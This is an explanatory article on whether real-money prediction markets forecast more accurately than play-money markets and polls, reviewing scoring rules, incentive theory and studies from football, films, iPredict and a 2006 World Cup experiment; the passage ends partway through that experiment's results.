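# Play-money and real-money forecasts: how their accuracy compares, and what that means for forecasts of AI milestones

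## How a stake could affect a forecast

Prediction markets and prediction polls both combine many people's opinions about a future event into a single probability. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on whether the event happens. Traders on a real-money market risk their own money, while those on a play-money market use a free currency, sometimes with prizes for the best performers. In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities instead of trading. A formula combines their answers, and the organisers score each participant's forecast after the event. A forecasting tournament ranks or pays participants by their scores on a fixed set of questions.

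Economists have tended to assume that people forecast better when they can lose their own money. Forecasts of AI progress now come from real-money markets, play-money markets and polls, so a reader who finds two different probabilities for the same milestone has to decide whether to trust one more because its forecasters had money at stake. That depends on how a stake affects forecasters, which it could do in several ways.

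### From a price to a probability

*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) uses the term "winner-takes-all" for the simplest contract, which pays a fixed sum, say 100, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 60, a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects a payout of 70 on average, and so expects to gain 10 by buying. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, and observers read the resulting price as the event's percentage chance.

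That reading depends on assumptions. The economist Charles Manski questioned it in 2004 with a model of traders who care only about expected profit and so stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33, a buyer with 100 to spend gets three contracts, while a seller with the same 100 can cover the possible loss on only one and a half. The market therefore balances only if there are twice as many sellers as buyers. This means two-thirds of the traders believe the chance is below 33%, but the average belief could be quite different from 33%.

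*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) models traders who dislike risk. If each trader's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it pleases, and beliefs are unrelated to wealth, the price equals the mean belief. Under other common assumptions about risk, the price is typically within one percentage point of the mean belief when beliefs span ten points. The gap is larger when beliefs are more scattered, and when the price is close to 0 or 100.

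Even when traders have real money at stake, prices near the ends of the scale can be inaccurate. In July 2003 TradeSports, a real-money exchange based in Ireland, offered a contract that paid 100 if the S&P 500 share index, then at 985, finished the year below 600. Traders could sell it at 5 or buy it at 8. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated from share-index options in Chicago that it should have cost about 1, so both prices for this very unlikely event were several times too high.

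A prediction poll produces a probability more directly. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, each participant enters a probability and can revise it later. The site publishes a Community Prediction, which its *Scores FAQ* describes as a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts. Without the time weights, answers of 90%, 60% and 30% would produce a forecast of 60%. Participants don't need anyone to take the other side, and having more to bet doesn't give their forecasts more weight.

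### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some sources also add the squared difference for the "no" outcome, which doubles the score.

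The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, and the best possible score is 0. The log and Brier scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster goes from 99% to 99.9% and turns out to be wrong, the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, while the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998.

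Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. A simple rule can easily lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability placed on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average under that rule, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% answer.

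A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, such as 14 times out of 20. Researchers usually check this by grouping forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points and counting the outcomes in each group. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose half of 100 questions resolve "yes". A person who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another person answers 90% to fifty of the questions, of which 45 resolve "yes", and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 do. That person is also perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are far more useful and have a Brier score of 0.09.

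### What forecasters stand to gain or lose

The usual division into real and play money hides a good deal of variety. At least five kinds of stake are in use.

| Stake | Can the participant lose? | Size of the reward | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money at risk | Yes, everything staked | As large as the bet and the exchange allow | Profit on each trade |
| Play money with prizes | No | Typically small, and only for a few | Mostly rank among traders |
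| Play money convertible to gifts or donations | Only if they bought the currency | Small, at a fixed exchange rate | Grows with winnings |
| Scored points and reputation | Only points and standing | From nothing to a share of a prize pool | Grows with the score, or depends on rank |
| Unpaid survey answer | No | None | Nothing |

Real-money stakes vary widely. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which academics at the University of Iowa run as a research project, agreed to cap each trader's position at $500 in return for tolerance from the US futures regulator. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) reports that the TradeSports contract on George W. Bush's re-election drew more than $15 million in trades over a year and a half. In August 2004, a contract on Bush winning the popular vote averaged 52 in Iowa and about 46 on TradeSports. A trader could in principle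 have bought on TradeSports and sold in Iowa, but Iowa's cap left little profit in doing so.

NewsFutures, a play-money exchange of the same period, gave every new player a small sum of play money and topped up anyone whose balance fell too low. At the end of each month, the richest players could bid in auctions for a few real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Players were effectively competing on rank, because winning an auction depended on having more play money than the others.

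Manifold, a play-money site that opened in 2021 and lets users write their own questions, has changed what traders have at stake. In 2022 it let them turn 100 units of its currency into a $1 donation to a charity of their choice, and argued that this gave people a stronger reason to bet correctly than points alone. When it later explained a change of model, Manifold said users had bought about $130,000 of the currency in total, while donations were on track to exceed $500,000, with most of the money coming from a grant rather than from traders. A scheme with cash prizes followed. According to Ahmed's *Manifold Predictions Review*, it ended in February 2025. The site's rules now prohibit converting the currency to cash, but users can still buy it and lose what they paid.

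Metaculus awards tournament prizes using its Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a person's log score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. Each participant's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their total, so someone with twice another's total wins four times as much, while anyone with a negative total receives nothing, however low it is. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives the example of a $1,000 pool and five forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600, 300, −600 and −1,500, who receive $762, $190, $48, nothing and nothing. Metaculus describes the scheme as "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions. Awarding prizes to the top few finishers makes the incentive problem worse because, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere and a co-author point out, finishing among the top few is a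 different goal from being accurate.

The prizes are modest. Metaculus announced that the Metaculus Cup would run three times a year with a $5,000 pool, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered $10,000 for forecasts that stood on 17 January. Shared among many entrants, either pool probably pays less per hour than most jobs. Reputation may motivate forecasters more than the money does.

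### Four routes from stake to accuracy

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), a comparison of two football markets, describes three functions of a prediction market: giving people a reason to report truthfully, giving them a reason to look for information, and combining their opinions. A stake could affect accuracy through each of these, and also by changing who takes part.

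Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, whether a point is worth a cent or a thousand dollars. The size of the stake matters when they have another reason to misreport. A forecaster who believes 70% but announces 90% to get attention worsens their expected Brier score by 0.04. If a full point is worth $1,000, the exaggeration costs them $40 on average. In an unpaid survey it costs them nothing. Economists call such answers cheap talk, and many suspect that play money doesn't prevent it. But trading for real money can also give people reasons to trade against their beliefs. Someone whose job depends on a candidate winning has reason to bet against that candidate as insurance, whatever they believe, and someone who gains from moving the price may trade at a loss to do so.

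The case for money is stronger when it comes to effort. Suppose a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, and a week of research would show that the true chance is 70%. With Iowa's $500 cap, a trader can buy 833 contracts and expect a profit of about $83, which won't pay for the week. A trader who could put in $50,000 without moving the price would expect more than $8,000. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point to the number of analysts on Wall Street as an example of what such incentives can produce. But effort helps only if there is useful information to find. Before the invasion of Iraq, markets on whether anyone would discover weapons of mass destruction there were as wrong as public opinion, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz attribute this to poor public information.

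A stake could also affect who takes part. Real money should attract people who know something and put off those who don't, but a market can't work with experts alone. If everyone trades purely for profit and reasons correctly, nobody buys, because an offer to sell suggests that the seller knows something. So a market needs some traders who trade for fun or overrate themselves, and their losses pay for the others' research. TradeSports found such traders among sports bettors, but trading on its more specialised policy contracts was thin. Play money has the advantage that anyone can join without a deposit, including people whose employer or country would not let them gamble. Because people choose their platform, a better record on a real-money site could mean that money made its users work harder, or that better forecasters went there to begin with. Only an experiment that assigns stakes at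 random can distinguish between these explanations.

Finally, a stake could affect how much weight each opinion gets. Theory favours play money here, at least at first sight. People bet more when they are more confident, which is useful information, and real money probably makes them more careful about how much they bet. But they also bet more when they are richer. Real wealth can come from an inheritance or unrelated skill, while people on an idealised play-money exchange can get rich only by forecasting well.

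Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, make the effect exact for traders who bet so as to maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth:

price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where p is a trader's belief and w is that trader's share of all the money. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by belief ÷ price. If it doesn't, the multiplier is (1 − belief) ÷ (1 − price).

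Suppose Ana thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening, Ben 60% and Cleo 30%. Each starts with 1,000 on the play-money exchange, but Cleo brings 8,000 to the real-money exchange because she has inherited a fortune. The event happens, and each trader then gives a second, similar event the same probability as the first.

| | Belief | Play money, before | Play money, after | Real money, before | Real money, after |
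|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,308 |
| Ben | 60% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,538 |
| Cleo | 30% | 1,000 | 500 | 8,000 | 6,154 |
| Market price | | 60 | 70 | 39 | 48 |

On the play-money exchange, Ana stakes 750 on "yes" at 60 per contract, and Cleo stakes 500 on "no" at 40. Each has 12.5 contracts, so the two sides match, and Ben sees no reason to trade. With real money, the same three opinions lead to a price of 39 instead of 60, only because of Cleo's inheritance.

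The example also shows a weakness in the argument for play money, because Cleo loses influence on the real-money exchange too. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that over any sequence of questions, the market's total log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share. If Ana is the best forecaster, this limit is 1.10 when she starts with a third of the money and 2.30 when she starts with a tenth. Over 100 questions, the difference between these limits is 0.012 per question. An unfair start should therefore matter mainly when there are few questions, or when Cleo keeps adding outside money to her account.

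Play-money wealth also depends on more than skill. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units, and another 1,000 for referring a friend. Users can also earn units through daily streaks or buy more. Luck matters too. If the true chance in the example was 60%, Ben was right, and one lucky outcome for Ana moved the play-money price from the correct 60 to 70.

Real money should help most where the relevant facts exist but take work to find, and where the prize is large enough to justify that work. Play money should do about as well, or better, where the facts are already public and the hard part is judging whose interpretation to trust. A prediction poll can make that judgment without stakes by giving more weight to people with good past scores. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that a market's weights may be no better than such a formula when forecasters' accuracy can be observed.

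### Why scores on different questions do not compare

A platform's Brier score, where lower is better, depends on the questions at least as much as on the forecasters, so comparing platforms' scores is not enough to test these predictions. A forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event will average 0.25 if every question is a true coin flip. A much weaker forecaster who answers 80% on questions where the true chance is 95% will average 0.07, despite being off by 15 points every time.

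Platforms also differ in how hard their questions are, since one may list hundreds of near-certainties while another lists only close calls. Timing matters too, because forecasts get easier as the event approaches. The Iowa markets' average error on presidential vote shares shrank as election day drew nearer. The rules for settling a question also vary. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides the final ruling, called the resolution, and may use their own judgement. Even careful wording can leave the answer unclear. In 1994 the Iowa markets offered contracts on how many Senate seats each party would win, and the day after the election, with some votes still uncounted, Senator Richard Shelby changed parties.

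Relative scores partly correct for question difficulty. Metaculus's Peer score compares people who answered the same question, so they all faced the same difficulty. But the score also depends on how skilled the other forecasters are. A score of +40 against a weak crowd may reflect less skill than +10 against a strong one, so the Peer score can't be used to compare two platforms with different members. Metaculus also computes a Baseline score, which measures a forecast against a flat 50%, but it is still easier to score well on easy questions.

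The cleanest remedy is to compare matched questions, which ask about the same event under equivalent rules, on two platforms at the same time. Even this comparison needs many questions. If the true chance is 70% and one platform says 70% while the other says 60%, the better forecast gets the worse score three times in ten, and its average advantage is only 0.01 on the Brier scale. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for that advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

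## The first direct comparisons, 2003 to 2010

By 2000 there was already evidence that people could forecast well by trading play money. David Pennock, a computer scientist, and three colleagues studied two play-money exchanges in *The Power of Play* (2000), a short version of which appeared in *Science* the next year. Players on the Hollywood Stock Exchange trade on film takings and entertainment awards, while those on the Foresight Exchange trade mostly on long-term scientific questions. Prices on both exchanges corresponded closely to how often the events happened, and some of the forecasts were more accurate than experts' forecasts.

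That left open whether traders with money at stake would have done even better. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues set out to answer this with football games in 2003. They knew of no earlier study that had compared the two kinds of market directly.

### A wager on football

The study grew out of an argument over a Pentagon-backed prediction market. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was backing a Policy Analysis Market on which people would trade on events in the Middle East, and the project collapsed after an outcry in Congress. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls that the plan's defenders, including the economist Justin Wolfers, said such a market needed real money to forecast well. Servan-Schreiber ran the play-money exchange NewsFutures, and on a *Washington Post* online forum he challenged Wolfers to bet that real-money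 markets were more accurate. Wolfers bet a bottle of Californian wine against a French one. Pennock joined them, as did Brian Galebach, who ran an online forecasting contest.

They used American football to settle the bet. The National Football League played 14 to 16 games a week, so results would come in quickly. NewsFutures and its real-money rival, TradeSports, offered the same winner-takes-all contract on each game, with unambiguous rules. The press also covered every team in detail, so traders on both sites could be well informed about the teams.

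That coverage also made football an easy test for play money, because journalists and bookmakers had already done much of the research that betting real money might motivate traders to do. The original dispute was about wars and terrorism, where useful facts are much harder to find.

From 4 September to 8 December 2003, a program recorded the last price on each exchange before noon, US east coast time, on the day of each game. This produced matched forecasts for 208 games, and the traders didn't know that anyone was collecting them. About 100 traders bet on a typical game on NewsFutures. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues didn't have the number of traders for TradeSports, but they inferred from the average of $7,530 traded on each contract there that the two crowds were roughly similar in size.

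The team also entered both sets of prices in Galebach's contest, ProbabilityFootball, where 1,947 people were giving probabilities for the same games by the same deadline. For each game, a contestant's score is

100 − 400 × (probability given to the losing team)²

A 60% forecast therefore earns 36 points if it is right and loses 44 if it is wrong, while a 90% forecast earns 96 or loses 224. This scoring rule is the Brier score on a different scale, so dividing a difference in points by 400 gives the difference in Brier scores.

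| Measure, averaged over 208 games | Contestants' average forecast | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Contest points (higher is better) | 9.32 | 12.41 | 12.43 |
| Log score (closer to zero is better) | −0.649 | −0.631 | −0.631 |

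Both exchanges had a Brier score of 0.219, against 0.227 for the average of the contestants' forecasts. Their total scores over the 208 games differed by about three and a half points, a tenth of what a single correct 60% forecast earns. Both were also well calibrated. Favourites had an average price of 65.1 on TradeSports and 65.6 on NewsFutures, and about two-thirds of them won on each exchange.

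The largest difference between the exchanges is in mean absolute error, and even that is tiny. This is the least reliable of the four measures because it isn't a proper scoring rule and rewards exaggerated forecasts. NewsFutures prices were slightly more extreme than those on TradeSports, so this measure probably makes them look more accurate than they were.

Both exchanges were ahead of 84% of individual contestants after the first week. By the fourteenth week, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th, and they finished the full season, including the play-offs, in 6th and 8th place. The average of the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th after fourteen weeks, still ahead of nearly all the contestants.

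NewsFutures traders did compete for monthly prizes, and by then the most successful had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance. The study therefore compared money that people could lose with small prizes that a few of them could win. Servan-Schreiber was also the chief executive of NewsFutures, so he had a commercial interest in the result, and he had bet a bottle of wine on it. This is a smaller concern than the choice of football, because Wolfers had bet on the other side and a program recorded the prices before games, which left little room for anyone's preferences to affect the data.

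### What 208 games could reveal

A study may find no difference because none exists or because the study is too small to detect one. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues reported a standard error of 6.32 points for the gap between the two exchanges. If that were the right standard error to use, the gap would have had to exceed about 12 points, or 0.03 on the Brier scale, to be statistically significant.

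But that figure is calculated as though the two sets of forecasts came from different games. When a strong favourite lost, both exchanges lost points, which doesn't show which of them was better. A paired test removes this shared bad luck by comparing the forecasts game by game. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran one called a randomization test. A computer randomly swapped the two forecasts for each game or left them alone, then calculated the new gap in average score. After 10,000 rounds, they counted how often the real gap was larger than the shuffled one.

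The real gap between NewsFutures and the contestants' average, 3.1 points or 0.008 in Brier terms, was larger than the shuffled gap 99.0% of the time, so the test could detect a difference of that size between two similar sets of forecasts. TradeSports led the contestants by almost the same amount, but its lead was larger than the shuffled gap 91.8% of the time, probably because its prices moved less closely with the contestants' average. The gap between the two exchanges was larger than the shuffled gap 1.2% of the time.

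We can roughly estimate from the published prices how small a gap in accuracy between the exchanges the study could have detected. The two prices for a game differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, which gives a root-mean-square difference of 4.4 points. For a typical game, that moves one exchange's Brier score up or down relative to the other's by about 2 × 0.468 × 0.044 = 0.041. Averaging over 208 games divides this by the square root of 208, leaving a standard error of about 0.003. The study therefore had about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.006 and about an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.008.

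A gap of 0.006 would be surprisingly large for two exchanges whose prices were so close. If every TradeSports price had been exactly right and NewsFutures prices had differed from them by the amounts recorded, the expected gap in Brier score would have been 0.044 squared, or about 0.002, which is less than one standard error. A gap that small would reach twice its standard error only after around 1,800 games. The expected gap could have been larger only if the two exchanges tended to miss in the same direction, one by more than the other.

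The remaining tests provide little evidence about which exchange was more accurate. In one, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues predicted the winner from both prices, using a linear regression. The best-fitting weights were 0.50 on TradeSports and 0.51 on NewsFutures, but the standard errors were 0.75 and 0.72, so the data would fit almost as well with all the weight on either exchange. In another, they calculated the returns of a hypothetical trader who bought or sold on one exchange whenever the other's price made the trade look profitable. Using NewsFutures prices to trade on TradeSports returned 4.8%, and doing the reverse returned 8.0%. This hints that TradeSports prices were slightly more informative, although nobody knows whether the trades were available at those prices. Since both strategies made money, the best forecast probably lay between the two exchanges' prices.

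Servan-Schreiber concluded in 2026 that "Money did not matter at all", and he makes similar claims for Hypermind, the play-money market he launched in 2014. The football results do show that a market can forecast well without real money, since NewsFutures beat more than 99% of the contestants. They are much weaker evidence that real money adds nothing, and mostly show that any benefit was small on questions where everyone could read the same newspapers and see the same betting odds.

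### The Dow, tennis and politics

*Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (2006), by E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz, extended the comparison of the same two exchanges beyond football. According to Luckner's *Predictive Power of Markets* (2008), it covered baseball, basketball and hockey games, tennis matches, golf tournaments, the direction of financial markets, and political questions such as whether John Edwards would be the vice-presidential candidate in the 2004 US election. Prices on the two exchanges were again close, with a correlation of 0.955.

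Rosenbloom and Notz used a test related to the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in the 1940s. In Wald's test, researchers weigh the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as it is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance as in an ordinary test. To compare two forecasters this way, a researcher can divide the probability that one gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the other gave, and multiply these ratios together as questions resolve. The logarithm of the running product is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores.

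Suppose one exchange always forecasts 70% and the other always forecasts 60%. The product is multiplied by 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or 1.17, each time the event happens, and by 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75, each time it doesn't. The researcher might choose the first exchange if the product rises above 19 and the second if it falls below 1/19, which keeps the risk of choosing wrongly to about 5%. If the true chance is 70%, the test takes about 120 questions on average. The number is this low partly because this version of the test assumes that the true chance is either 70% or 60%, not something in between.

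Rosenbloom and Notz found no significant difference for team sports, which agrees with the football study. In the rest of their results, as summarised in Gruca, Berg and Cipriano's *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2008), TradeSports was significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US share index, would rise or fall on a given day, and on a small set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics. Luckner describes the real-money advantage as slight.

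Heavier trading doesn't explain this advantage, because the play-money exchange was much busier. Traders exchanged an average of 7,600 contracts per market on NewsFutures and 201 on TradeSports, where the least active market had only one contract traded. Play-money contracts cost no real money, so the two counts don't measure the same thing, but if volume alone produced accuracy, NewsFutures should still have been much more accurate.

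Rosenbloom and Notz offered two explanations. The first was that traders on both exchanges could look up bookmakers' odds on team games, which gave everyone a good forecast to start from. The second was that on other questions, where no such guide existed, people who knew something would trade on the exchange where they could make money from it. This account matches the theoretical case for real money quite well, but it doesn't fit all of the data. Bookmakers also offer odds on tennis and golf, which were in the group of events where real money did better.

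The Dow contracts raise a different problem. Whether the index will finish the day higher becomes easier to predict as the day's trading goes on, because traders can see how far it has already moved. If the last trade was at two o'clock on one exchange and half past three on the other, the later price has an advantage that doesn't depend on whether the exchange uses real money. Football prices from noon on game day are much less sensitive to an hour's delay.

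Their other explanation was that traders who lose on a real-money exchange eventually run out of money or patience, while the top-ups on NewsFutures let bad forecasters carry on indefinitely. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had argued almost the opposite, that play money ends up with the people who forecast best. Both can happen on the same exchange. A topped-up beginner had little influence on the price beside a trader with thousands of times as much play money, though hundreds of beginners betting the same way might have had some.

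### Films, and where play money ends up

The Iowa Electronic Markets had run markets on films as well as elections. To see whether the real-money advantage extended to films, Gruca and colleagues compared Iowa's forecasts for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007 with those of the Hollywood Stock Exchange.

The two exchanges had different payout rules. On the Hollywood exchange, each new player received 2 million play dollars, and a share in a film paid one play dollar for every $1 million the film took at the US box office in its first four weekends. A price of 75 was therefore a forecast of $75 million. On the Iowa exchange, traders bought contracts on ranges, and only the contract with the correct range would pay a dollar. The James Bond film *Die Another Day* had five ranges, from "$90 million or less" to "more than $120 million".

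Gruca and colleagues derived a single forecast from the Iowa prices by finding the bell curve that best reproduced them. On the night before *Die Another Day* opened, the prices of the five contracts, scaled to add up to a dollar, were 4, 6, 13, 28 and 49 cents. The best-fitting curve was centred on $119.7 million. The Hollywood price that night was 127, and the film took $134.4 million in four weeks. The Iowa contracts covered 29 days of receipts and the Hollywood price only 25, so the comparison isn't exact, but Gruca and colleagues judged each forecast against its own total.

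Gruca and colleagues measured error as the gap between forecast and outcome, divided by the average of the two, so forecasting half the true figure counts as the same error as forecasting double. The average error was 0.31 for the play-money exchange and 0.41 for the real-money one. If the exchanges were equally accurate, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, just missing the usual 5% threshold for significance. They correctly reported no significant difference, but the result leans towards play money and does not support the idea that real money does better outside sport.

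The play-money forecast was closer for eleven of the 19 films and the real-money forecast for six, with two ties. With so few films, a few of them can make a large difference. *Tears of the Sun* and *The Fountain* account for about two-thirds of the total gap, and without them the average errors are 0.29 and 0.33. The exchanges also tended to make similar errors, with a correlation of 0.93. Both forecasts for *The Matrix* were less than half of the $117 million it earned.

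*Tears of the Sun* is a good example of how a chance to profit can fail to attract informed traders. The Iowa traders were so sure it would take more than $60 million that the contract for that outcome cost 87 cents. The film took $41 million. Anyone who had expected that could have bought the winning contract for about 3 cents and made more than thirty times their money. But only students and staff of academic institutions could trade in Iowa's film markets, so a cinema manager or studio accountant who knew better had no way to profit.

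Many of the Iowa traders weren't risking their own money either. In nearly half of the markets, all the traders were business students who received a $5 or $10 account as part of a course and had to submit a forecast and make at least two trades. Gruca and colleagues point out that people may gamble more freely with money they have been given. If this was why Iowa did worse, the gap should be concentrated in those markets. But the play-money exchange was ahead by an average of 0.11 in the eight markets that the film-by-film results mark as having only traders who had been given accounts, and by 0.09 in the other eleven, so the free accounts don't seem to be the main reason.

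A second test used Iowa's format and checked which range each exchange had favoured for each film. Both exchanges were right for seven films and wrong for another seven. Iowa alone was right for three, and Hollywood alone for two. Gruca and colleagues then compared log scores and again found no significant difference, with −0.24 for Hollywood and −0.28 for Iowa. Because Hollywood shares gave no probabilities, the researchers had to use Iowa's price for whichever range the Hollywood forecast fell in. The comparison therefore tests which range each exchange pointed to, and gives little evidence of how good its probabilities were.

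Gruca and colleagues also used the Hollywood exchange to test the claim that play money flows to skilled forecasters. If it does, and if their growing wealth improves the price, a play-money market should become more accurate as it ages. They calculated the exchange's forecasts of opening-weekend takings for more than 560 films by dividing each film's final price before trading stopped by 2.9, the exchange's standard ratio between a film's four-weekend total and its first weekend.

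| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 137 | 140 | 134 | 156 |
| Average error | 0.374 | 0.295 | 0.331 | 0.363 |

The error fell in the second year, then rose almost to its starting level. The differences between years were not quite significant, and accuracy showed no sign of steady improvement.

Gruca and colleagues suggest that newcomers undid the effect. The exchange had 350,000 registered traders in 1999 and more than a million by May 2003, and each started with 2 million to spend. Skilled traders profit from inexperienced ones, but inexperienced traders can also push prices away from a good forecast faster than skilled traders push them back. This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because the researchers didn't observe who held the money or how well those traders forecast.

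The trend may also be flat because the study started too late to catch most of the improvement. The exchange opened in April 1996, so by 1999 its players had already had almost three years to win or lose play money. Beygelzimer and colleagues' result on wealth-weighted markets implies that a bad starting distribution of wealth adds only a limited amount of error in total, however long trading continues, so most of the benefit from sorting good forecasters from bad ones may come early. The films of 2002 may also have been harder to predict than those of 2000. The results still count against the stronger claim that a play-money market keeps getting more accurate simply by staying open.

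### One exchange with two currencies

All these studies compared one website with another. Luckner objects that TradeSports and NewsFutures differed in more than their currency. For example, TradeSports charged a fee on each trade, and the two sites had different numbers of traders, so nobody can be sure that money caused any difference the researchers found. The objection is stronger for the film study, where the contracts also differed.

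iPredict, an exchange in New Zealand, offered a way round part of this problem because it listed real-money and play-money contracts on the same site. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, analysed 44,169 trading observations from it. When they pooled all the trades, play-money contracts were slightly more accurate, but not significantly so. When they compared contracts on the same events, the real-money contracts were significantly more accurate.

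These results can both be true. Suppose all questions are either easy or hard, and real money gives a slightly smaller error on each kind. If play-money traders make more of their trades on easy questions, their average error can still be lower. In this invented example, the bottom row is the average of the errors above it, weighted by the share of trades on each kind of question.

| | Real money | Play money |
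|---|---|---|
| Average error on easy questions | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Average error on hard questions | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Share of trades on easy questions | 50% | 70% |
| Average error over all trades | 0.150 | 0.142 |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled figure mixes the effect of money with the effect of question difficulty, and the same-event comparison removes the effect of difficulty. The same-event result is therefore more relevant to whether a stake improves a forecast.

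The trading data still need some caution. A contract that trades a thousand times provides a thousand prices but only one outcome, so tens of thousands of trades contain far less independent evidence than their number suggests. The football study had a small version of this problem, with 416 team prices from 208 games, and adjusted its regression for it. The adjustment matters much more with trading data, because treating every trade as independent would make a difference in accuracy look far more certain than it was.

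Contracts on the same event may also be traded at different times. If people traded the real-money contract mostly in its final days, its prices would look more accurate because the outcome was nearly known. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy found that the time left before a contract expired explained less of the variation in accuracy than they had expected, but that accuracy was related to the volume of orders.

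iPredict's users also chose for themselves whether to trade for dollars or play money. A user who knew something about an event would presumably pick the contract that paid dollars, leaving the play-money contract to people who knew less or cared less. That would be a real advantage of real-money markets, but it would come from who traded, and it might shrink or disappear if informed people had only a play-money market to use. On this point, comparing two separate websites may be fairer, because each can have its own committed experts.

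The stakes on iPredict were also small. According to the New Zealand Initiative's *Kalshi's billion-dollar rise shows what iPredict couldn't achieve in NZ*, traders could at first deposit no more than $2,000, a limit that later rose to $10,000, and accounts holding five or ten dollars were common. Stakes that small could hardly pay for research, so if real money did improve these forecasts, it probably did so by attracting better-informed traders or making people a little more careful.

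The table arranges the results by type of question.

| Question type | Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football | Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | 208 games, 2003 | Brier score and three others | No significant difference; Brier score 0.219 for both |
| Team sports | Rosenbloom and Notz | Football, baseball, basketball and hockey games | Sequential test | No significant difference |
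| Daily direction of the Dow | Rosenbloom and Notz | Daily rises and falls | Sequential test | Real money significantly more accurate |
| Tennis, golf, politics and others | Rosenbloom and Notz | A small set of events | Sequential test | Real money significantly more accurate |
| Box-office takings | Gruca and colleagues | 19 films, 1998–2007 | Percentage error | Play money 0.31, real money 0.41; not significant |
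| Mixed events, pooled | Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy | 44,169 trading observations | Forecast accuracy across all trades | Play money slightly more accurate; not significant |
| Mixed events, matched | Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy | Contracts on the same events, from the same data | Forecast accuracy on equal contracts | Real money significantly more accurate |

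## Experiments that changed what forecasters were paid

These comparisons couldn't fully separate the effect of a financial stake from differences between the people who chose each market. An experimenter can separate the two by recruiting one pool of people and randomly assigning them to payment schemes.

Experimenters rarely make people risk their own savings, so they mostly compare ways of paying out the experimenter's money. The results still help to separate three easily confused questions: whether pay makes people work harder, whether it makes them report what they believe, and whether it improves their forecasts.

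### Three ways to pay World Cup traders

In *How to Pay Traders in Information Markets*, Luckner and Weinhardt tested three payment schemes during the 2006 soccer World Cup. According to Luckner's longer account, 60 undergraduates at the University of Karlsruhe in Germany were randomly divided into three groups of 20. Each group traded play money on its own copy of the same exchange, which had a market for each of the last 20 matches. Each market had three contracts, one for each team winning and one for a draw after normal time, and the correct contract paid 100 units.

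Students in the fixed-pay group received €50 each, however well they traded. In the rank-prize group, the top three traders received €500, €300 and €200, and the other 17 got nothing. Students in the performance-pay group received money in proportion to their final play-money balance, with an average of €50. Each scheme cost about €1,000.

| | Fixed pay | Rank prizes | Performance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
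| Trades | 1,520 | 962 | 1,319 |
| Markets with no trades | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Matches where the highest-priced contract was correct | 7 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average price of the correct contract | 40.8 | 51.7 | 26.6 |
| Average sum of a match's three prices | 97.7 | 102.8 | 53.3 |

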